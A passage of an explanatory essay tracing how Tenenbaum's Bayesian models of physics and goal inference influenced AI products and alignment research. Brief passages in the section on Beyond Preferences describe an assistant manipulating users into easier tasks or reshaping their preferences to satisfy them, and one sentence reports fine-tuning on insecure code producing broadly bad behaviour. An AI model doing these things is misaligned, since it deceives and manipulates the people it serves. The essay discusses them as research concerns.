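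GraphCast was trained on 39 years of weather records. It produces a forecast in under a minute on one of Google's AI chips, while the best conventional system of the time, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, took about an hour on a supercomputer. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 measures, which covered different quantities, heights and numbers of days ahead. Part of this advantage could have come from blurring, because smoothing over uncertain details lowers a forecast's average error. Lam and colleagues checked this by blurring both systems' forecasts, and GraphCast was still more accurate on 88% of the measures. Other forecasters have since adapted GraphCast. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024), for example, describes how to retrain it on Canadian data.

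GraphCast still simulates the world step by step from local interactions, but it has little else in common with the block-tower model. Its nodes are points on a map, whereas the nodes of the 2016 model were objects a person would recognise. Tenenbaum originally asked how people learn from very little data, but GraphCast was trained on decades of it and is not meant to explain how people think. Some hand-written physics remains indirectly, because the training data combine real observations with the output of a conventional weather model. GraphCast also makes a single forecast, while the block-tower model averaged several uncertain ones. GenCast, a 2024 successor that Battaglia also worked on, returned to using multiple predictions. It produces many possible forecasts and estimates how likely each kind of weather is.

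### Language models that learn from their own reasoning

Goodman's best-known contribution to industry is STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a method for training language models. Eric Zelikman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, published it in 2022 with Yuhuai Wu, Jesse Mu and Goodman. Researchers already knew that language models often do better if they write out their reasoning before answering, but few datasets contained worked reasoning to train them on, so STaR lets a model produce its own.

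The researchers first give the model a few worked examples, then have it answer a large set of questions, writing out its reasoning each time. They keep only the reasoning that led to a correct answer. For each question the model got wrong, they give it the correct answer as a hint and have it generate new reasoning. If that reasoning leads to the correct answer, they keep it too, but remove the hint. They then train the original model on everything they kept and repeat the process with the improved version. On a test of common-sense questions, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) scored 72.5% with this method. The same model scored 60% when trained to answer without reasoning, and a version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger scored 73%.

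The method checks only the final answer. The common-sense test had five options per question, so a model guessing at random would be right one time in five, and some bad reasoning would end up in the training data.

STaR has a clear mathematical connection to Tenenbaum's work. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a line of reasoning, given a question and its correct answer, is

P(reasoning | question, answer) ∝ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

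Generating many attempts and keeping those that reach the right answer is a way of sampling from this distribution. The wet-grass program did the same when it discarded every simulated day on which the grass stayed dry. Du Phan and colleagues at Google made this connection explicit in 2023, treating the reasoning as a hidden cause of the answer. STaR also resembles DreamCoder, which trained its neural network on problems it had already solved.

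Goodman worked on both Church and STaR, so it is plausible that Tenenbaum's ideas influenced STaR, but none of this proves that they did. Game-playing programs had been learning from their own best moves for years, and Zelikman and his colleagues related their method to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions. STaR also reasons in ordinary text and has no explicit model of the world, whereas a Church program has its assumptions written in code and calculates what follows from them.

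The link to OpenAI is also uncertain. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry, which a person familiar with it described as similar to STaR. Two months later OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning. Both methods reward reasoning that ends in a correct answer. But OpenAI has not published the full details of how it trained o1, and its researchers could have reached the same idea without STaR.

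### Goodman's company

Goodman joined Google DeepMind in 2024 and later co-founded humans& with Zelikman and others. Zelikman had worked at Elon Musk's company xAI in the meantime. Writing for one of the investors in humans&, Ramakrishnan says in *Announcing our investment in humans* that the company wants AI to help people understand one another and work together. In January 2026, humans& raised $480 million at a valuation of $4.48 billion from investors including Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Google's venture capital arm.

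Its first model, Persimmon, came out on 10 September 2026. Simplify's *Humans And*, a profile on a jobs site, says that Persimmon simulates group chats and that the company tests whether it matches the pace and give-and-take of real conversations. The profile also reports that Persimmon scored 60.7% on a measure of coherence over 80 turns of conversation, compared with 98.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Predicting what several people will say to one another is close to a subject that Tenenbaum's group has studied for years, how people work out what others believe and want. This shared interest does not mean that Persimmon contains the kind of explicit model his group would build.

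Other former students of Goodman's have joined established AI laboratories. Mu, who co-wrote STaR, and Alex Tamkin went to Anthropic. Their connection to Tenenbaum is through Goodman, whom he trained, and their jobs are weak evidence that they brought Tenenbaum's ideas to the company.

### Common Sense Machines

One start-up, Common Sense Machines, set out to build a product much closer to the MIT research. Max Kleiman-Weiner, who finished a doctorate under Tenenbaum in 2018, was a co-founder and its chief executive, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Max Kleiman-Weiner, PhD*. Tejas Kulkarni, a former DeepMind researcher, co-founded it in 2020. In a company description on the games-industry jobs site Work With Indies (*Common Sense Machines*), the founders are described as MIT PhDs and faculty who aim to build AI that can turn what it sees into a 3D simulation.

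Kulkarni had worked on this problem with Tenenbaum. In 2015 they published Picture, a probabilistic programming language for understanding images, with Mansinghka and Pushmeet Kohli. A program in Picture starts with a guess about what objects are in a scene, draws the scene with computer graphics, and adjusts the guess until the drawing matches the real image. This is often called inverse graphics, because it reverses the usual process of producing an image from a description of a scene. It would supply the step that the block-tower study left out, turning an image into a description that a physics engine can use.

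The company kept the goal of recovering a 3D scene from an image, but its business became making 3D models for games. Its main product, Cube, turned sketches, photographs or written descriptions into objects that a game designer could use, according to Gunderson Dettmer, the law firm that represented it in the sale to Google. The company was still trying to add something like the abstract models that babies develop, according to a Boston Globe article quoted by MIT News. A 3D model of a chair records its shape and surface, but predicting whether the chair will tip over also requires knowing its weight and the forces on it.

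Google bought the company in January 2026. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind goes on acquisition spree with three AI deals* reports that the company had about twelve employees and was last valued at $15 million, and that the team was joining DeepMind. A Google spokesperson confirmed the purchase but not the price, according to GMT8 Press. The team had experience generating 3D objects, but it is not public whether Google also wanted their ideas about common sense.

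### Do commercial models need a physics engine?

The leading commercial AI systems are trained neural networks with no hand-written physics engine inside. They may still learn something that does the same job, and the experiment with stacked blocks that Tenenbaum cites in the *Daedalus* essay bears on this. In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (first posted in 2023, published in January 2025), Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues showed the tower images from Lerer and colleagues' study to several vision-language models (LLMs that also accept pictures), including OpenAI's GPT-4V. They asked whether each tower would stand and, in a separate test, how many blocks would fall if someone pulled one out, as in Jenga. None of the models matched people's physical judgments as closely as people matched one another's.

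A lack of practice might explain the poor results. *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition* (2025) describes an attempt to fix this by giving vision-language models extra training on the correct answers. The models improved at the tasks they had practised, and in some cases their judgments became more like people's. But the improvement did not reliably carry over to pictures that looked different or to other kinds of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues had found much the same with image-recognition networks in 2016.

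That makes the failure to generalise more important than the low scores, which are now old. GPT-4V dates from 2023, and the models on sale in late 2026 are several generations newer and much better at reasoning about images, so they might pass the original test easily. A fairer test of Tenenbaum's view would use unfamiliar objects and new questions about the same scene, as the 2013 study did when it moved from falling towers to bumped tables. If a neural network handled those as well as people do, it would show that a system can learn to reason about everyday physics without a built-in physics engine.

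## How did inferring people's goals become alignment research?

The block-tower model predicts what objects will do by simulating physics. Other members of Tenenbaum's group took a similar approach to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, using a model of planning in place of the physics engine. From about 2015, some of them applied the same models to alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend and in accord with human values or norms.

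### Reading a goal from a path

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people infer a goal by asking which one would make the observed actions sensible. Rebecca Saxe is an MIT neuroscientist who studies how people think about other minds. The three had outlined the idea in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005). It is another use of Bayes' rule:

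P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely the observer thinks each goal is before anyone moves. P(actions | goal) comes from a model of planning, which finds the best route to each goal and gives efficient steps a higher probability than wasteful ones. The model allows for some randomness, since people don't always take the best route.

Suppose a woman is equally likely to be heading for A or B. A step towards A has a probability of 0.9 if A is her goal, and 0.3 if B is. After one such step, the probability that A is her goal is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. After two such steps, it is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.09), or 90%.

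In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot, which they were told was an alien, move through mazes with three marked goals. The film paused at various points so they could rate how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. An alien heading for goal B would have taken the shortcut through the gap, so when it went around the wall instead, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even at a point when its latest steps fitted both goals equally well.

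The best version of the model, which let the alien's goal change along the way, had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings. But a simple rule, that the alien wants whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96. The two made similar predictions for most paths, so the best evidence for inverse planning comes from the few paths where they differ, such as the detour around the gap.

That model assumed the alien could see the whole maze. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017). In one of their cartoons, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and had hoped to find it behind the building, although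 no Mexican truck appears in the cartoon. Their model reaches the same conclusion by tracking what the student can see, how that changes his beliefs, and whether a meal is worth the walk.

Sixteen people judged 73 scenarios of this kind. The model's correlation with their answers was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A rule based only on the direction of movement did about as well on beliefs (0.77) but much worse on desires (0.62). The model's figure for desires is less impressive than it looks, because the scenarios were variations on seven basic situations and the model could not predict the small differences in people's ratings within each one. In a second, more demanding experiment, participants could not see where the food carts were and had to infer their locations from how someone searched for them. Here the model's correlation was 0.91 and the movement rule's was 0.61, even though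 the researchers had fitted 48 weights in the rule to people's answers.

Julian Jara-Ettinger, one of the co-authors, has studied how effort affects these judgments. On his account, people expect others to weigh rewards against costs. A child who climbs to a high shelf for a biscuit when an apple is within reach must like biscuits much better. If she takes the apple, she may still prefer biscuits, but not enough to climb for one. Liu and Spelke (2016), who study infants' understanding of other people, cite experiments by Jara-Ettinger and colleagues as evidence that children reason about costs and rewards by age five.

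*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to goals that concern other people. A helper wants someone else to succeed, and a hinderer wants them to fail. To tell them apart, an observer has to infer what the person being helped or hindered is trying to do, and then whether the other person's actions make it easier. An AI assistant faces much the same task when it tries to help someone who hasn't spelled out what they want. Noah Goodman and Owain Evans, who did his doctorate in philosophy at MIT, both contributed to the paper and later worked on that problem together.

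### A separate start in AI

The idea also came from outside Tenenbaum's group. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, a machine-learning method of inferring a reward function from behaviour. They wanted machines to learn tasks whose goals are easier to demonstrate than to write down. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum cited their work in 2009 and treated "inverse planning" and "inverse reinforcement learning" as names for the same kind of inference. Russell later argued that AI systems should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from what they do. Alignment researchers could therefore come to value inference through his work, without drawing on Tenenbaum's.

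The two traditions also mixed. In 2017 Griffiths, Hamrick and several Berkeley roboticists, including Jaime Fisac and Anca Dragan, published a paper on what they called pragmatic-pedagogic value alignment. They pointed out that a person who knows a robot is watching will often teach it by choosing the most informative action. For example, a cook might start with an ingredient that only one recipe uses. A robot that expects to be taught can learn more from that choice than one that assumes the cook doesn't know it is watching.

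### People who do not do what they want

Any method that infers people's values from their behaviour has trouble with a smoker who wants to quit. If the method treats every departure from the best choice as random noise, it will conclude that someone who smokes every day values smoking. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) kept some random noise in their model but added two specific kinds of error, false beliefs and inconsistent plans.

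They modelled inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value. At that rate, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person takes $100 now instead. But $110 in 31 days is worth about $3.44 and $100 in 30 days about $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day, the person changes their mind and takes the $100.

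In the paper's main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Beth has similar tastes but knows her weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Evans and colleagues wrote each kind of planner as a short program in WebPPL, then used Bayesian inference to find the combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases that best explained a path. When a person chose doughnuts twice and the café once, the model put the probability that they preferred the café at 59%, because one trip included a detour around the doughnut shop. A model that didn't allow for inconsistent planning inferred that the person preferred doughnuts.

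Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% chose the café. Evans and colleagues took this as support, but it is weak because an even split is well within the seven-point margin of error. Stronger evidence came from a separate experiment in which 120 people rated possible explanations for the two routes. They rated yielding to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth.

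The paper ends with an explicit link to alignment, arguing that people will have to delegate choices to AI systems and that these systems must therefore learn what people value despite the mistakes people make. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, helped pay for the work.

Evans and Stuhlmüller then wrote an online textbook with John Salvatier and Daniel Filan on modelling agents as probabilistic programs, but Evans and Stuhlmüller both later moved away from inverse planning. Stuhlmüller founded Ought, a non-profit that studied how to break difficult reasoning into steps people can check. Its research assistant, Elicit, became a separate company in 2023. Evans turned to the behaviour of LLMs. He co-wrote TruthfulQA, a 2021 test of whether LLMs repeat common misconceptions. In 2025, he and colleagues reported that training a model to write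 insecure code could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. These projects address alignment but use little of Tenenbaum's method.

### Can behaviour reveal what people want?

In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann raised a more basic difficulty. Behaviour depends on what a person wants and on how they plan, and an observer sees neither directly. A man who always buys doughnuts may love them and choose sensibly, or he may hate them and always choose what he wants least. Both explanations predict the same purchases, so their likelihoods in Bayes' rule are equal. However many doughnuts he buys, the odds between the two explanations stay at their prior value.

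Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simpler explanation, as scientists often do, does not settle such ties, because the absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one, or simpler. They concluded that an AI system needs some assumption about people that does not come from watching them.

One reply is to supply the assumptions that people already use to infer each other's goals. Evans and colleagues did this in part by testing their model against human judgments, but they also wanted a better standard, because people can misread each other. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest another reply in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, based on resource rationality, a theory that Griffiths helped develop. It holds that people make good use of limited time and brainpower. It predicts which mistakes are likely, such as following a habit when planning would take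 too long, so an observer need not consider every possible kind of error.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right to say only that this "may avoid" the problem. Finding the worst choice takes as much computation as finding the best, so limited computing ability alone does not rule out the man who hates doughnuts. The reply also depends on the assumption that people are trying to get what they want, which is very reasonable but is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann said would be necessary.

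### Helping people who plan badly

Tan Zhi-Xuan had already built resource limits into goal inference. In a 2020 system, developed with Tenenbaum, Mansinghka and others, the simulated person plans only a few steps ahead, acts, and then plans again. If a player in a maze needs two keys to reach a gem but wastes one on the wrong door, a model that assumes perfect planning will tend to infer that the player did not want the gem. Zhi-Xuan's model can infer that the player wanted it but failed to think far enough ahead. A 2021 extension also allowed for confused goals and slips in carrying out a plan, and it explained people's judgments better than models that did not allow for such mistakes.

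Another question was where the list of possible goals comes from. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues studied this with a game in which people watch someone stack lettered blocks and guess the word being spelled. Their model uses the letters already in place to suggest likely words, then discards those that would make the player's moves irrational. It was about as accurate as a model that compared hundreds of words on every move, but took far less computation.

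Another system, from 2024, infers a person's goal from both their actions and their spoken instructions. A person walking towards a red door might say "can you get me that key?" when there are several keys. The system considers possible goals and the plans that would achieve them, and an LLM estimates how likely the person would be to give that instruction under each plan. If the walking favours the red door by 3 to 1 and the words by 4 to 1, together they favour it by 12 to 1. The system then takes the action that is best on average across the possible goals, weighted by how likely each is, so it can help before it is certain of the goal.

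In two simulated settings, one with doors and keys and the other a household, this system was more accurate and more helpful than GPT-4V, and it came close to the judgments of human raters. Current assistants might do much better than GPT-4V. The simulations also gave the system exact rules for what each action does, which an assistant in a real kitchen would not have.

*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley et al., 2026), which Tenenbaum and Saxe coauthored, points out that each model in this line of research covers only one situation, such as a student choosing among food trucks. None represents the general theory of mind that a person brings to all of these situations. The paper proposes that such a theory resembles a small programming language, with built-in commands such as "knows" and "wants", that the mind can use to assemble a new model when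 it needs one.

### From preferences to social roles

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* questions both the aim and the methods of this research. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles instead of trying to satisfy people's preferences. They present the paper as a broad review and do not claim to prove any of its premises.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start from the premise that no single scale of value can represent what people care about. Someone choosing between a poor life in a democracy and a comfortable one under a dictatorship may find neither better, yet not consider them equal. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives every outcome a number, so one life must score higher or the two must tie. One objection is that the person will eventually choose, so a number may be a good enough approximation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues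 accept this for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against price. Their premise applies more strongly to an assistant that advises someone on every part of life.

They next deny that a rational agent must have such a scale. The usual argument is that an agent without one can lose out through a series of trades. Suppose a woman cannot rank a job in Paris against one in Rome, but prefers Paris with a bonus to Paris without. She might swap Paris with the bonus for Rome, then Rome for Paris without the bonus, and end up worse off by her own standards. She can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects to such rules because he thinks a rational choice should depend only on what can still happen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject his principle, and the dispute remains unresolved.

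This matters for AI safety because an assistant that adds up its rewards over all its tasks has a reason to talk its user into setting easier ones. If it could not rank one series of tasks above another, it would have no such reason. But the paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build this property into a large system reliably.

The third premise is that a person's preferences are the wrong target even for an assistant that serves only that person. Preferences change with experience, adapt to hardship and respond to pressure, and an AI system could satisfy them by changing them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) develops the same worry, arguing that if success means satisfying the preferences people express, a system that respects its users scores no better than one that shapes what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI system should aim to be a good assistant, one that admits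 uncertainty about what the person values, leaves hard choices to them and refuses to harm others. They add that current training already works somewhat like this, because raters judge whether a chatbot's answers are helpful or harmless, not whether they personally enjoy them.

Someone who defends preferences as the target can answer that people also have preferences about how an assistant should treat them, so the new target is largely the same as the old one. The ideal also leaves difficult cases open. For example, users will disagree about whether an assistant that tries to talk someone out of a risky but legal plan is giving good advice or interfering.

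The last premise concerns society as a whole. A result by the economist John Harsanyi implies that, under certain assumptions, an AI system serving many people should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that summing people's utilities makes no sense if individuals lack utility functions, and that no central planner could compute the sum anyway. The sum can also ignore legitimate claims. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the writers could reasonably demand a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore favour many AI systems, each governed by norms that the affected people have agreed on.

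Agreements tend to reflect bargaining power, though, and people with little of it may get a poor deal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that no AI company has an incentive to build a system that serves all of humanity impartially. The same incentives could lead a company well ahead of its rivals to refuse to negotiate. This makes the political side of their proposal its weakest part. Their case against treating preferences as fixed is much stronger.

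### Agreement, moral judgment and proof

Max Kleiman-Weiner had studied how people learn moral principles. In a 2017 model he developed with Saxe and Tenenbaum, a person's utility includes the utilities of others, each with its own weight. A learner infers these weights from other people's choices and can learn a general principle, such as favouring relatives, from a few cases. Kleiman-Weiner also modelled how players in a game work out whether someone is trying to cooperate. This research explains how people's values can depend on one another, but it does not determine which values an AI system should adopt.

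Sydney Levine, Zhi-Xuan, Tenenbaum, Goodman and their coauthors took up that question in a 2025 paper on resource-rational contractualism. Contractualism is the view that the right rules are those people could agree to. Since people can't negotiate every decision, they propose that AI systems use shortcuts, such as following a familiar rule in ordinary cases and imagining how the affected people would bargain when the case is new or the stakes are high. The difficulty is that a system must first recognise that a case is unusual, or it may apply a familiar rule that fails there.

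Tenenbaum and Zhi-Xuan also contributed to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), led by the mathematician David Dalrymple, with co-authors including Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The proposal has three parts: a model of how an AI system's actions affect the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof or gives a bound on the risk. Probabilistic programs are one natural way to write the world model. But the guarantee covers only what the model includes, so a proof that a delivery robot will never hit a pedestrian is of little use if the model omits children who run into the road.

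### Uptake in AI laboratories

There is no public evidence that a leading AI company uses Bayesian inverse planning to align its main models. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, shares some of its mathematics. People compare a model's answers, and the method infers a reward function from their choices, assuming that they usually pick the better answer. But the formula for such noisy choices comes from older work in psychology and economics, and the method doesn't model how a person forms plans or beliefs. Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, is closer to the idea of role norms. Anthropic published it in 2022, two years before *Beyond Preferences*.

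According to IEAI (2026), a research brief from an AI ethics institute in Munich, most widely used AI systems are still built on the assumption that following people's preferences means following their values. The brief cites Zhi-Xuan and colleagues for this claim, so it shows that their criticism has been read, but it is not independent evidence of what companies do.

Goodman is a more direct personal link. His profile on the website of LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, describes his work at Google DeepMind as focused on AI safety and the later stages of training language models. It is unclear from the profile whether that work draws on inverse planning.

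LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to have no goals of its own and to make predictions that people can inspect. This resembles Tenenbaum's preference for explicit models of the world. LawZero does not specify Goodman's role, but its *Team* page lists him, with his Stanford post, near the heads of METR and Transluce, two organisations that study AI systems from outside the companies that build them. This suggests that he is an adviser.
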